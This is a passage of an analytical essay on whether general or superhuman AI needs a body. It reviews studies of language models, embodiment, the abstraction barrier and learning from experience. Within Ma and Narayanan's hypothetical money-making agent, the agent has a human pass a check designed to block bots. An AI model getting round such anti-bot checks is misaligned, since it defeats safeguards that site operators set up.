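Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, compared models with people on about 4,442 English words. The human ratings came from two existing collections, the Glasgow Norms and the Lancaster Norms. For the Glasgow Norms, 829 people rated words on qualities such as how pleasant or exciting they are and how easy it is to picture what they refer to. For the Lancaster Norms, 3,500 people rated how much they experience what each word refers to through six senses and through actions of five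 body parts. The researchers gave four models almost the same instructions as the human raters and ran each model four times. When they asked the models how they experienced a word through sensing or moving, they got replies that the models had no body, so they asked how human beings experience it instead.

People disagree about such ratings, so for each quality, Xu and colleagues checked whether a model agreed with individual people less than people agreed with one another.

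| Kind of quality | Qualities rated | Comparisons across four models | No evidence that the model agreed less | Of these, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not directly sensory or motor | 7 | 28 | 16 | 7 |
| Sensory | 6 | 24 | 4 | 4 |
| Motor | 5 | 20 | 2 | 2 |

GPT-4 was the only model to reach the human benchmark on any sensory or motor quality. The rank correlation between its average ratings and the human averages was 0.93 for pleasantness, 0.76 for touch and 0.66 for hand and arm actions. It had therefore learned a good deal about bodily experience from people's reports, though less than about emotion.

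Xu and colleagues give two possible explanations for the motor gap. People may describe their movements less often than other things, leaving less text to learn from, or knowledge of movement may depend more on having a body. Only the second would support the argument for a body, since better descriptions could close the gap if the first were true.

Training on images seems to have helped. GPT-4 and Gemini were trained on images as well as text, while their predecessors, GPT-3.5 and PaLM, were trained only on text. The more closely a quality was related to vision, the more GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5, and this relationship explained about 70 percent of the variation in its gains. It explained 26 percent of the variation in Gemini's gains over PaLM. However, GPT-4 differed from GPT-3.5 in many other ways, and OpenAI has not disclosed enough to separate their effects. Xu and colleagues also found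 that DeepSeek-V3, a text-only model, performed comparably to GPT-4, so training on images cannot be the only way to reach that level.

Newer work makes the gap look less permanent. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* cites a study by Wu and colleagues in which extra training on some of the Lancaster ratings substantially improved models' performance. These ratings are reports from people with senses and limbs, so the result suggests that a fairly small amount of second-hand information can replace some of the experience the models lack. The models that Xu and colleagues tested also date mostly from 2023, so their scores are weak evidence about the best systems of late 2026.

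Even a permanent gap would not show that a model lacked general intelligence, because the ratings measure how closely its concepts resemble ours. A model could misjudge how strongly people experience flowers through smell and still do a florist's accounts correctly. In *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025) value the experiment mainly as a way to separate what language and the senses each contribute to human concepts.

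### Does grounding need a body?

Kremelberg's case rests on neuroscience. When people understand language about actions, their brains use some of the same sensorimotor areas as when they act. Some researchers trace even mathematics and other abstract thought back to bodily experience. Kremelberg argues that grounding a word as simple as "chair" takes physical skills, including reliably detecting chairs and responding to them appropriately. On this view, the artificial body should be as similar as possible to a human one, and designers should plan the whole system around it from the start. Adding a few sensors to a robot would not be enough. Kremelberg concludes more cautiously that if embodied experience is not the only way to give a machine's symbols meaning, it may at least be an efficient one.

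Tan and Jaiswal argue from the limits of language. A caption such as "a person smiling" is one interpretation of a scene, and it leaves out whether the person is happy. Any explanation of why a banana is ripe enough to eat eventually depends on somebody having eaten bananas of a similar colour without harm. Tan and Jaiswal conclude that the explanation is rooted in embodiment, and they are right that somebody had to eat the bananas. But the person giving the explanation need not have done so. A shopkeeper who is allergic to bananas can learn from customers which ones are ripe, and a program can learn from the same reports. The abstraction barrier concerns whether a program could also form new basic concepts this way, which matters more for superintelligence than for AGI.

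The brain evidence has a weakness that *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment* (Ostarek and Bottini, 2021) calls the consistency fallacy. Researchers often cite results that fit embodied theories without checking whether the results fit rival theories equally well. For example, after people read that a ranger saw an eagle in the sky, they recognise a picture of an eagle faster if its wings are outstretched. They may have pictured the bird as they read, or they may have worked out its shape without picturing it. Similarly, activity in the motor areas may accompany understanding without being necessary for it.

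A better test is to study people who lack the relevant bodily experience. According to motor simulation theories, we understand other people's movements by covertly imitating them, so someone born without arms should have trouble understanding arm movements. *Typical action perception and interpretation without motor simulation* (Vannuscorps and Caramazza, 2016) reports eight experiments with people born with absent or severely shortened arms. Despite some variation between individuals, the participants perceived, predicted, understood and remembered arm actions as efficiently as other people. They also had the same bias, seeing a moving arm slightly ahead of its real position unless that position would be awkward for a human body. Researchers had previously treated this bias as a sign of motor simulation.

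Several other cases are consistent with this result. *Effect of biomechanical constraints in the hand laterality judgment task* describes a man born without arms who could tell pictures of left hands from right hands as quickly and accurately as the comparison group. Like them, he was slower when the pictured hands were in awkward positions. In *Efficient recognition of facial expressions does not require motor simulation*, some people born with facial paralysis recognised expressions efficiently, though according to the study they may have developed unusually good vision to compensate.

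Seven years later, Vannuscorps and Caramazza partly revised their view. *Effector-specific motor simulation supplements core action recognition processes in adverse conditions* (2023) compared eight people born without typical arms with 27 other people. Both groups recognised ordinary videos of mimed actions equally well. When the actor was replaced with a few moving dots that marked the main joints, the people born without typical arms were significantly less accurate at recognising arm actions than leg actions. An earlier study of five of them had suggested that vision alone was enough even in extreme conditions, because two of the five had done slightly better with arm actions. The researchers revised that conclusion after adding three participants and a new analysis. Having moved an arm apparently helps a person to recognise arm movements when there is little to see, but it is not necessary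 when the view is clear.

Ostarek and Bottini explain the limits of such results. Bodily simulation might be necessary for thinking about actions, helpful but not necessary, or irrelevant. The studies rule out the idea that people must simulate an action with their own motor system to understand it. They cannot rule out that people need some kind of bodily experience, because a person born without arms has spent a lifetime watching other people use theirs.

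Colour allows a stricter test, because people can experience it only through sight. Blind people judge the similarity of words such as "sparkle" and "glimmer" almost exactly as sighted people do, but they may rely on qualities that other senses share, such as intensity and steadiness. In another study, people blind from birth did not seem to know the typical colours of animals. They have to learn these colours from what sighted people say, which is an unreliable guide. Language models may have the same difficulty with movement, since much of what everybody knows from experience never gets written down.

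All these participants also had most of a body. They could feel hunger, balance and touch, and they had inherited brains that evolved to control bodies. No experiment on people can show what a mind with no body would be like. Even if human infants were proven to need bodies, a machine might learn in another way. Kremelberg writes that the evidence "likely applies to all agents", but gives little reason to think so.

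Theories of grounded cognition do not always require a body. *Issues in Grounded Cognition and How to Solve Them* points out that the particular situation and regularities in the environment, such as the downward pull of gravity, also help to ground concepts, and a body is one means of contact with these.

### Learning causes by acting

Paolo and colleagues argue that language models learn which words tend to occur together, whereas an embodied agent can learn what causes what. Their main experimental example is a 1963 study by Richard Held and Alan Hein, in which two kittens rode a carousel that only one of them could move. Both kittens saw the same things, but only the one that controlled the movement developed normal vision.

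The experiment is good evidence that action matters, but weaker evidence that a body does, because the passive kitten also had a body. It lacked the chance to act and see what changed as a result. A software agent has that chance whenever it edits a line of code and reruns the tests. The experiment also concerned vision, and reasoning might develop differently.

Ma and Narayanan accept that an agent must interact with something to understand causes. Without interaction, they argue, a program can imitate and predict patterns of symbols but cannot generalise beyond its training. They add that the environment must have consistent rules but need not be physical. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 fit this view, because Astra worked out the goals by acting in environments that contained no physical objects.

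### How much of a body?

Writers who agree that AGI needs embodiment mean very different things by the word.

| Source | What counts as embodied | What would have to come before AGI or with it |
|---|---|---|
| Kremelberg | A physical body as similar as possible to a human one | An advanced humanoid robot |
| Tan and Jaiswal | Sensing and acting in a physical or virtual environment | An agent with at least a virtual body |
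| *NeuroAI and Beyond* | A physical, biological or simulated system with sensors, actuators and a lasting identity | An agent in a good simulator might do |
| Paolo and colleagues | Anything that perceives, acts on, and learns from its environment | Interactive software might do |

Paolo and colleagues count an intelligent internet router as embodied if it learns from the network's traffic and adapts to it. They also consider social media recommendation systems closer to embodiment than language models are, because these systems constantly learn from how users react. By this standard, a software agent that learned from the results of its own commands would count as embodied. This makes the claim that AGI needs embodiment much easier to defend, but the claim then has no bearing on when robots will arrive.

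Only Kremelberg's version of the argument would seriously upset the three-stage order, and it has the weakest support because the evidence does least to show that a humanlike body is necessary. Tan and Jaiswal have a separate argument for physical robots. They think that most discerning researchers will not fully accept that an AI is an AGI until it has successfully controlled a robot in the real world for a long time without careful supervision. That may be a good prediction about what will convince people, but it doesn't show that the system needed a robot to become intelligent.

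### Ma and Narayanan's reply

Ma and Narayanan accept that intelligence requires grounding but deny that it requires a body. They define embodiment as presence in physical space, so they do not count a program that acts only on data as embodied. Their disagreement with Paolo and colleagues is partly about how to define embodiment, because both sides think an agent needs feedback from an environment.

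They begin with five established definitions of intelligence, including Legg and Hutter's, and argue that an agent with four properties would satisfy all five.

| Property | Does it require grounding? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Motivation | Yes | Symbols alone do not make one situation better than another |
| Prediction | No | Language models predict text well from its statistical patterns |
| Understanding causes | Yes | The agent has to find out what its own actions change |
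| Learning from experience | Yes | The agent has to know whether a result was an improvement |

Prediction alone satisfies none of the five definitions, so Ma and Narayanan conclude that grounding is necessary. They then argue that a system can have each property without a body. A language model can learn from human feedback which answers are better, and tools and programs let it act and observe the results. Learning by trial and error has produced superhuman players of chess and Go, and other AI systems have predicted the shapes of proteins and discovered mathematical algorithms.

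Critics could object that these examples come from different systems. A program that plays Go superbly may be unable to do anything else, so showing that each property can exist without a body does not show that one bodiless system can have all four at a human level. Ma and Narayanan address this with a thought experiment about a language model on a server. It can browse the internet, keep notes in files and write programs to use as new tools. A cooperative human sets it a goal, answers its questions and carries out its direct instructions, but all the ideas must come from the model.

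The agent's goal is to make a certain amount of money in a fixed time. It could look for websites where it can sell code fixes or data processing, or build small programs and charge people to use them. It would ask the human to transfer money, verify an identity or pass a check designed to block bots. It would then compare how much each method earns, expand the best ones and try others. The agent could judge from its income whether its plans were working, and it could not change that income by producing more persuasive text. Ma and Narayanan see this as grounding without a body.

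The human performs a few physical steps but contributes no plan, which weakens the possible objection that the human lends the agent a body. A better objection is that embodied people made the internet. The agent inherits their concepts, prices and customs, so the example does not show that intelligence could arise in a universe where nobody had ever had a body. This doesn't affect the order of the stages, because embodied people have already built the internet.

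Ma and Narayanan also answer three common objections. The first is that computers are physical objects and so already have bodies. They reply that a computation can move to different hardware without changing its result. The second is that digital environments carry too little information to replace reality. They answer that digital samples can reproduce a continuous signal exactly if the sampling rate is at least twice the signal's highest frequency, and that human senses have limited resolution. They consider the shortage of information a practical problem. The third is that a machine needs a body to develop physical intuition, such as a feeling for how objects fall. They reply that an agent whose environment isn't physical can be intelligent without such intuition, and that AI systems have learned about gravity from images alone. But they admit that learning this way is extremely inefficient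 and that bodily experience may be the only practical way to acquire physical intuition.

They think AI could arise without embodiment, but they concede that it will probably arise from embodiment first, because a complex and consistent simulated environment is so hard to create. If they are right, embodiment would come before general intelligence without being necessary for it.

Events since January 2026 count against that forecast. If Astra is an AGI in the cognitive sense, a system without a body reached AGI first. Ma and Narayanan's own example suggests why. Software, mathematics and the internet already offered environments with consistent rules, so developers did not have to build a complete artificial world. Tests for programs and checkers for proofs both give a clear pass or fail.

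### Goertzel's middle position

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who was then building a system called Novamente, reached a similar view about whether AGI needs a body more than twenty years earlier, but drew a different practical conclusion. He thought that an AGI without a body was possible in theory, but that trying to build one would be foolish because it would be so hard to teach. Once programmers have built a system capable of general intelligence, they still have to give it the knowledge that a child picks up without effort.

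One way to give a program common sense is to write it down. By 2004, the long-running Cyc project had recorded well over a million relationships in formal logic, but Goertzel judged that this was far from everything a small child knows. Cyc listed 14 senses of the word "in", and none captured exactly what people mean by it. Goertzel expected teaching through conversation alone to be painfully slow. Texts on the internet already contained the necessary common sense, but he thought a program would need common sense to understand them.

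A body could give an AI system thousands of examples of one thing being in another. Moving around would also give the system practice at planning, and learning about its own body would prepare it to understand its own mind. Turing cited Helen Keller to show that a machine could learn without eyes or legs, but Goertzel stresses that she had a human brain and a sense of touch all over her body. He would prefer a robot with sensitive skin to the usual one with a camera and a few bump sensors. He warns that a machine with a very different body would form a different picture of the world, even if people filled its memory with human common sense.

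But Goertzel did not want the machine to learn everything through its body. He called that approach pure embodiment and recommended "impure embodiment", in which the system also learns from conversation, text and databases. For example, a programmer can supply the rule that if one person gives something to another, the second person then has it. The rule doesn't cover whether the giver still has it. Someone who gives away a ball no longer has it, but someone who gives another person a cold may well still have it. The system can learn such differences from experience more easily if it already knows the rule.

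Language models have since avoided the circular problem that worried Goertzel. They learned grammar and common sense together from ordinary text, without anyone supplying either one first. His point about efficiency has held up better. Xu and colleagues note that GPT-3 learned from text that would take a person about 20,000 years to read, while a child learns to talk in a few years with the help of eyes, hands and other people. Learning without a body was very inefficient, but developers could do it because people had already written the text.

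## Does superintelligence need to learn from the physical world?

Learning from human text may be enough for AGI, but a superintelligence would have to discover things that nobody has written down yet. This is the starting point of the best argument for the bridge claim, which is that a program can become as intelligent as a person by reading but cannot go far beyond people unless it learns from the physical world itself.

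### The abstraction barrier

Genewein and colleagues list this argument among the possible obstacles between AGI and superintelligence. They call the obstacle the abstraction barrier, the hypothesis that existing human concepts limit any AI trained mainly on the products of human thought. They credit it to Alexander Lerchner of Google DeepMind, one of their co-authors. The argument has four premises:

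- A superintelligence must be able to form new basic concepts, as people once formed the concepts of force and causality.
- An AI trained on human products inherits its concepts from people, and can recombine them but not add to them.
- New basic concepts have to come from raw sensory data.
- A new concept is useful for predicting the world only if it survives a check against physical reality.

If all four premises are true, a superintelligence has to interact with the physical world. Genewein and colleagues call the requirement in the last premise the embodied bottleneck. They leave open whether it exists, saying only that superintelligence may require systems that form abstractions directly from sensor data. If the bottleneck is real, they say, AI's rapid progress on benchmarks is a poor guide to future progress, because the benchmarks cover knowledge that people have already defined and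 can verify.

Even if the argument is sound, it does not establish the bridge claim. It shows only that a superintelligence needs some contact with the physical world, which a thermometer can provide. The bridge claim also requires the premise that this contact must come through robots that can do most physical tasks.

### A library that ends before Newton

Genewein and colleagues illustrate the barrier by imagining a modern AI model trained on as much text as today's models, but with no scientific knowledge from Newton's time or later. They think it very unlikely that the model could reason its way to general relativity, let alone quantum mechanics, because it would lack the concepts of calculus, universal gravitation and electromagnetism.

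They are probably right about the outcome, but the reason matters. Suppose the library closes in 1686, the year before Newton published his *Principia*. It already contains Christiaan Huygens's work on circular motion, which implies that a body circling at distance *r* once every *T* seconds accelerates towards the centre at

a = 4π²r / T²

The library also contains Johannes Kepler's discovery that, for the planets, T² is proportional to r³. Combining the two makes *a* proportional to 1/r², so the Sun's pull weakens with the square of the distance. The same books give the Moon's distance as about 60 Earth radii. If the Earth's pull follows the same rule, the Moon's acceleration towards the Earth should be 1/3,600 of a falling stone's, and its orbit shows that this is very nearly true.

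A model would still have to think of applying one law to stones and planets, and it would need new mathematics to handle elliptical orbits properly, but it would not need new observations. Newton took most of his astronomical measurements from other people. Universal gravitation was therefore a new concept that somebody could have reached from published work, and the thought experiment gives no reason why a model could not.

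Later physics is different because the library lacks the evidence for it. Quantum mechanics grew out of precise measurements of the light that hot objects and glowing gases give off. General relativity explained a tiny drift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers identified only in the nineteenth century. People can form new concepts, but even a brilliant team locked in the same library would almost certainly have found neither theory.

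The thought experiment thus removes both the later concepts and the later measurements. A better test would give the model the measurements as tables of numbers, without the theories that explain them. If it still failed where human physicists had succeeded, that would be evidence for an abstraction barrier. If it succeeded, the model in the original thought experiment would have lacked only data.

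Silver and Sutton (2025) give a similar example about training data in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They write that an agent trained on human reasoning from 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem through spirits, and one trained on reasoning from 1,000 years ago through God, while one from 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. People moved beyond each way of thinking by forming hypotheses, running experiments and revising their principles. Silver and Sutton conclude that even a sophisticated agent will become an "echo chamber" of existing human knowledge without such feedback. Their example supports the premise about checking ideas against reality, but is weaker evidence about whether an AI could think of the ideas.

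### What Lerchner's argument shows

The original argument for the barrier, made in *The Abstraction Fallacy* (Lerchner, 2026), is about how concepts form. In Lerchner's account, a person or animal forms the concept of red by meeting many red things, filtering out their differences and keeping the stable core they share. Somebody who has the concepts "red" and "whale" can imagine a flying red whale without having seen one. Lerchner accepts that AI can simulate the rules for such combinations flawlessly, but denies that it has the concepts.

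One objection is that computers already extract stable cores. A clustering algorithm can sort unlabelled pictures into groups, one of which may contain the red things, and calculate the centre of each group. Lerchner replies that the centre is only a position in a space of numbers, and that it becomes a concept when it belongs to a subject who experiences red.

This reply makes sense in Lerchner's paper, which is about consciousness, but it does not show that the algorithm will perform badly. A machine that finds the red group can pick ripe tomatoes whether or not it experiences anything. Lerchner even expects highly capable AGI, and describes it as a sophisticated tool without feelings. Genewein and colleagues need separate evidence to extend the argument from consciousness to capability, as they do when they suggest that computation alone cannot *discover* new basic concepts.

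A robot body would not supply what Lerchner thinks is missing either. He agrees that sensors and motors can link a system's symbols to the things they refer to, which solves part of the symbol grounding problem. But he compares the result to a weather model that receives live readings from the atmosphere, which may improve its forecasts but does not turn the model into weather.

Supporters of the bridge claim therefore face a dilemma, because a robot body makes no difference under either view of what forming a new concept requires. If it requires conscious experience, then on Lerchner's account a computer cannot do it, whether or not it is in a robot. If it requires only finding stable patterns that nobody has named, a program might do it with any sufficiently rich stream of data.

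Lerchner's claims about consciousness are disputed. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) argues that earlier critics such as John Searle anticipated them, and that consciousness depends on physical processes like those that keep an organism alive. A LessWrong post, *computation enables action exploding the simulation fallacy*, calls it absurd to say that machine consciousness is impossible, because there is nothing magical about biological brains. If the post is right, the original argument for the barrier fails, and with it the reason for thinking that computation could never produce a concept.

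### The mathematics of 2026

The premise that AI can only recombine human concepts is easiest to test in mathematics, where AI has made its most impressive discoveries. The best known, OpenAI's proof on the Navier–Stokes problem, shows that the equations can produce infinite speeds in a finite time when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Genewein and colleagues mention it along with several other results, including a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the speed advantage of quantum computers. That proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. AI systems have also written hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in a single batch and found faster ways to multiply matrices.

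These results rule out one version of the barrier, that an AI trained on human work can only repeat what people already know. Nobody knew the answer to the Navier–Stokes problem, but people had posed it in concepts familiar to mathematicians, so an AI could have solved it by combining those concepts in a new way. The origin of the method is also disputed. According to Live Science, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work.

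Whether the proofs contain new concepts depends on what counts as new. Every definition in Lean reduces to more basic ones that the system already has, so by a strict standard any proof in Lean is a recombination. By the same standard, most human mathematics would not be new either. For example, a group is a set with an operation that obeys a few simple rules, and sets, operations and rules are all older or simpler ideas. If the concept of a group is only a recombination, then recombination can produce one of the central concepts of modern algebra.

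A more useful standard is that a concept is new if it reveals a common structure in problems that people had treated separately, as groups did for equations and symmetries. By this standard, an AI proof could contain a new concept even though that concept reduces to old ones. A good test is whether mathematicians adopt definitions that first appeared in AI proofs and use them on other problems. Adoption usually takes years, so it is too early to apply this test to the results of autumn 2026.

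Older evidence from games suggests that AI can find useful patterns that are not in any human data without learning from the physical world. The program AlphaZero learned chess and Go by playing against itself, without human games to imitate. Silver and Sutton say that it discovered fundamentally new strategies, which changed how people play. But the rules of Go are simple and completely known, so the program could generate as many games as it needed, and each result was certain to be correct. Physicists don't have that certainty, because they are still trying to find the rules.

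The mathematical results are also relevant to the first premise. If a system can settle one of the most famous open questions in mathematics with concepts it inherited, fewer discoveries may need new basic concepts than the argument assumes. But Genewein and colleagues require a superintelligence to excel at virtually all tasks, and some of those, such as replacing a failed theory in physics, probably do need new concepts.

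### Could a collective get past the barrier?

Genewein and colleagues' own reply is that even if the barrier kept every individual AI at roughly human level, a very large group of them might still be superintelligent. The group could divide the work, and its members could run fast and share what they learned almost instantly. Human science also depends on this kind of cooperation. Genewein and colleagues remark that Einstein could not have derived general relativity if he had needed to farm or hunt for food, even with every earlier scientific text at hand.

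The Navier–Stokes proof fits this reply well. Live Science reported that about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours. Genewein and colleagues' test for superintelligence uses a similar number of human experts working for ten years. The proof solved only one problem in one field, but it shows that a large group of agents can do far more than any ordinary mathematician.

A larger group of AIs helps only if each member has some chance of success. If one attempt had a one-in-a-million chance of producing an important new concept, a million independent attempts would have about a 63 percent chance of producing at least one. If the barrier is absolute, a million attempts would all fail. Einstein's colleagues could free him to think about gravity, but someone in the group still had to be able to think of curved space.

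The reply therefore works only if the barrier is weak, meaning that it makes new concepts rare rather than impossible. If the barrier is absolute, the group can be superintelligent only at problems that existing concepts can solve. Even if the barrier is weak, copies of one model may make similar attempts, so a million copies may achieve far less than a million independent attempts would. Genewein and colleagues say it is still an open question how much similar models can gain by working together.

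### Learning from experience

Silver and Sutton think AI can get past human knowledge by learning from the results of its own actions. They think human data is not enough because most of the high-quality data that could improve a strong system has run out or soon will, and because human data can't contain theorems, technologies or scientific breakthroughs that don't exist yet. An agent's own experience has neither limitation. As the agent becomes more capable, it encounters harder problems and generates better data.

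One example is AlphaProof, a program that proves mathematical theorems. It started from about 100,000 formal proofs that mathematicians had written over many years. It then generated and learned from about 100 million more by trying out steps in a formal system that could check them.

Silver and Sutton also want to change how agents are rewarded. Developers often train language models on people's ratings of answers, and people usually rate an answer before anyone has acted on it. An expert can read a cake recipe and predict that the cake will be good, or somebody can bake the cake and report how it tastes. An agent trained on reports of the taste can discover a recipe that is better than the expert realises, which an agent trained on the expert's predictions can never do. Silver and Sutton call rewards like the taste report "grounded" because they come from the consequences of an action.

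This is a strong argument against learning only by imitation, but a weak argument that superintelligence needs robots. The user can bake the cake. Silver and Sutton's other sources of grounded reward include exam results, profits, heart rates and carbon dioxide measurements. A system trying to find a stronger material could even take its reward from a simulator. The physical actions they describe are operating a telescope remotely and controlling a robotic arm in a laboratory, and neither requires general embodiment.

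Their argument also weakens the premise about inherited concepts, because developers no longer train AI only on human products. Genewein and colleagues point out that trial-and-error training on artificially generated tasks now plays a major part in building language models. The abstraction barrier applies to systems trained *mainly* on human products, which describes new systems less and less well.

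David Silver has since founded a company, Ineffable Intelligence, to test a more extreme version of the idea. Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* explains that the company trains agents from an environment alone, without human data. Sequoia, an investor in the company, describes the goal in grand terms, as a machine that derives the laws of physics from first principles. If such an agent rediscovered concepts such as force, it would show that a machine can form basic concepts without human text. If it did so in a simulator, it would also show that physical contact isn't always necessary, though it would be rediscovering laws of motion that the simulator's programmers had already built in.

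### Uzwyshyn's case for a humanoid

Uzwyshyn draws a more physical conclusion from some of the same ideas. His essay opens with a talk Richard Sutton gave in December 2025. According to Uzwyshyn, Sutton showed a video of a nine-month-old exploring a playroom, reaching for a rattle and feeling a wooden block, and told the audience that this was what they could not build.

Uzwyshyn thinks abstract thought grows out of such play. He takes this from the linguist George Lakoff, who argued that people understand abstract ideas through metaphors drawn from bodily experience. A child who often watches the level rise as a cup fills comes to connect "more" with "up". This connection later helps the child understand what it means for prices to rise. In Uzwyshyn's plan, a humanoid agent first learns connections like these. It then builds a library of skills and predictions, learns to work with people,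 and finally keeps learning without limit until its strategies surpass human intuition.

For the second stage, he relies on OaK, Sutton's design for an agent that forms its own concepts. The agent notices a feature in its raw sensory data, such as the noise a rattle makes, and sets itself the task of producing it. It practises until it has a reliable skill, learns to predict the skill's effects, and uses those predictions to plan. Each new skill can reveal further features, so the cycle can continue. This is a plausible outline of how a machine could get beyond inherited concepts, but it is still a design, and it doesn't specify what kind of body the agent should have. An agent could go through the same cycle with a proof checker, a microscope or a computer network.

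A humanoid is a strange choice given Uzwyshyn's own argument that the shape of a body determines what its owner can know. A person divides space into front and back, an octopus thinks about which gaps it can squeeze through, and a warehouse robot represents space as a flat grid of obstacles. If that is right, a humanlike body should lead to humanlike concepts. A machine meant to discover what human intuition misses would do better with senses that people lack.

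His technical evidence does not show that a body is necessary either. He reports that transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, did no better than chance at deciding whether a sequence of 500 digits contained an odd or even number of ones, while a bilinear recurrent network got every answer right. An agent that has to keep track of objects over long periods may well need such a network, but adopting one only requires changing the software. His evidence on timing comes from a fitness coach that watches people exercise on video and decides when to speak, a task that requires seeing the exercises but not doing them. The coach scored 0.56 on a measure of good timing, where random timing scores 0.50.

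### Bandwidth instead of a body

Neil Lawrence, a machine learning researcher, offers another explanation of why people form abstractions. It uses the word "embodied" in an unusual sense, which makes it easy to mistake for an argument in favour of robots. Lawrence (2017), in *Living Together*, defines an intelligence's embodiment factor as

embodiment factor = computing power / communication bandwidth

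An intelligence with a high factor can communicate only a tiny fraction of what it computes. Lawrence gives rough figures for a desktop computer and a human.

| | Computer | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power (operations per second) | About 10 billion | About a billion billion |
| Communication (bits per second) | About 1 billion | About 100 |
| Embodiment factor | About 10 | About 10¹⁶ |

The human figure for computing power is an estimate of what it would take to simulate a brain, so it could be wrong by a large factor. The human rate of communication is also uncertain. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024) puts it at about 10 bits per second, which would make the human factor ten times as large. The gap between people and computers is so large that neither uncertainty matters much.

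In his lecture notes, *R255*, Lawrence expresses the same gap as a length of time. A person giving a talk says about 160 words a minute, or, at 12 bits a word, roughly 2,000 bits a minute. At that rate, a person would need about 15 billion years to communicate everything their brain calculates in one second, assuming that the brain performs 16 billion billion calculations a second and that each takes one bit to report. A computer would need only minutes to transmit everything it calculates in one second.

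Lawrence thinks this limitation shaped the human mind. Because people can say so little, they have to choose their words well and rely on listeners to work out the rest. This requires each person to have an internal model of the world and of other people. In Lawrence's example, somebody comes home to find their partner sitting in silence after bad news about the partner's mother, and goes to the kitchen to make a hot drink. The partner hears the kettle and understands that the other person knows. Almost no information passes between them, but the exchange means a great deal because each has a detailed model of the other.

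Genewein and colleagues see a possible problem for AI. Machines can exchange huge amounts of raw data, so they may not need to compress it into a few deep concepts. They may never learn to form such concepts, or may form very different ones. Training on human text seems to pass on many human abstractions, but Genewein and colleagues say it is unclear whether that is enough.

If Lawrence is right, a robot body would not solve the problem. His clearest example of an embodied intelligence is Jean-Dominique Bauby, a magazine editor who could move only his left eyelid after a stroke. Bauby wrote a book by blinking, at about two minutes a word, or six bits a minute. He could barely act on the physical world, but his embodiment factor was more than 300 times that of an ordinary speaker. A robot, by contrast, can send its camera images, joint positions and entire memory to other robots over a fast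 network, so its embodiment factor is as low as an ordinary computer's.

To imitate the human condition, engineers could instead restrict how much AI agents can tell one another. This might encourage the agents to develop compact concepts, but a narrow channel is not enough by itself. A supercomputer that performs a billion billion operations a second and sends its results down a 100-bit-per-second line has the same embodiment factor as a person. If it only forecasts the weather, it will not develop a theory of anyone's mind, because it would also need goals that depend on being understood.

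### Does robot training make a model more intelligent?

A robot body could still help if learning to move made a model better at thinking in general. Beaulieu and Kriegman (2023) doubt this in *Glamour muscles*. They argue that choosing actions in physical space is not different in principle from choosing them in a more abstract space, such as language. Practice at moving should therefore produce skills for solving physical problems, and there is no special reason to expect more. They think living bodies matter because of their constant effort to maintain and reshape themselves. A household robot that technicians repair and recharge would have general embodiment without making this effort.

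The best-known early experiment was PaLM-E, a model Google researchers introduced in 2023. It converted camera images and robot sensor readings into the same kind of embeddings that its language model used for words. The researchers trained it on both robot tasks and general image and text tasks. PaLM-E did much better at the robot tasks than models trained on robot data alone, so general knowledge helped with robotics.

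There was less evidence that the extra training improved PaLM-E's language ability. The smallest version lost about 87 percent of its original performance at generating language, while the largest, with 562 billion parameters, lost about 4 percent. A bigger model could thus learn about robots without forgetting much, but this doesn't show that learning about robots made it more intelligent.

Forgetting was still a problem in 2025. *ChatVLA* (2025) reported that robot training can overwrite the connections between images and text that a model has already learned, and that learning to control a robot and learning to understand images can interfere with each other. Researchers at the robotics company Physical Intelligence reported a similar problem in *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025). When they attached a new component for controlling movement to an existing model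 and trained the two together, the new component's training signal damaged what the model already knew. They solved this by blocking that signal from reaching the original model and continuing to train the model on general data.

These studies were designed to build better robots, so they do not directly test whether physical experience improves scientific or mathematical reasoning. They also used very little robot data compared with the text that language models learn from, and a much larger amount might have other effects. For now, the evidence for a general benefit is weak. Engineers have had to protect models' general knowledge from robot training, while the systems that produced the mathematical results of 2026 reached that level through software.

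### Instruments, simulators and bodies

The premise that ideas need checking against reality is stronger than the others, because thought alone cannot establish which of two consistent theories describes the actual universe. But an AI can get the evidence in many ways.

| Source of experience | New facts about the physical world? | What the AI can change | Does it take general embodiment? |
|---|---|---|---|
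| Proof checker | No | The proof it attempts | No |
| Simulator | No, only consequences of the rules built into it | Anything the simulator allows | No |
| Telescope | Yes | Where and when it looks | No |
| Laboratory arm | Yes | The experiments the laboratory can run | No |
| Records of orders and deliveries | Yes, but in human categories | What it orders | No |
| General-purpose robot | Yes | Most things that a person could change by hand | Yes |

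A simulator can reveal consequences of its rules that its programmers never noticed, as a chess program does for the rules of chess, but it cannot reveal that the rules themselves are wrong. However long an AI experiments with a simulator built on Newton's laws, it will never find the part of the drift in Mercury's orbit that those laws cannot explain, because finding it requires observations of Mercury.

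In *Grounded Scaling*, Ding and Wang (2026) agree that an AI that perfectly imitates human text will inherit human concepts, and that to get further it needs evidence that a new concept matches something real. They suggest looking for this evidence in commercial supply systems, where an AI can check, without controlling any robots, whether a payment cleared, a shipment arrived or a product met its specification. They predict that learning from such systems will lead to new concepts faster than learning from simulations or from data the AI generates itself, and they say what results would prove them wrong.

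Ding and Wang work for Alibaba, which runs this kind of system. Their proposal is limited because, although records of payments and deliveries can confirm an AI's predictions, people have already sorted the recorded events into human categories. A new basic concept is more likely to come from unsorted data, such as the raw output of a particle detector or a gene sequencer.

Instruments like these have long let scientists study what the body cannot sense. Nobody can feel a magnetic field or see an atom with the naked eye, but people developed modern physics by reading dials, photographs and printouts. An AI can read the same outputs, and far more of them, but without hands it cannot build the instrument, fix a leaking pump or prepare an unusual sample. While people do this work, the AI can learn from the physical world without a general-purpose body, as the agent in Ma and Narayanan's thought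 experiment relied on a person for a few physical steps. General-purpose robots would start to matter if an AI needed more experiments than people and specialised machines could carry out.

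## How much physical experiments would slow progress

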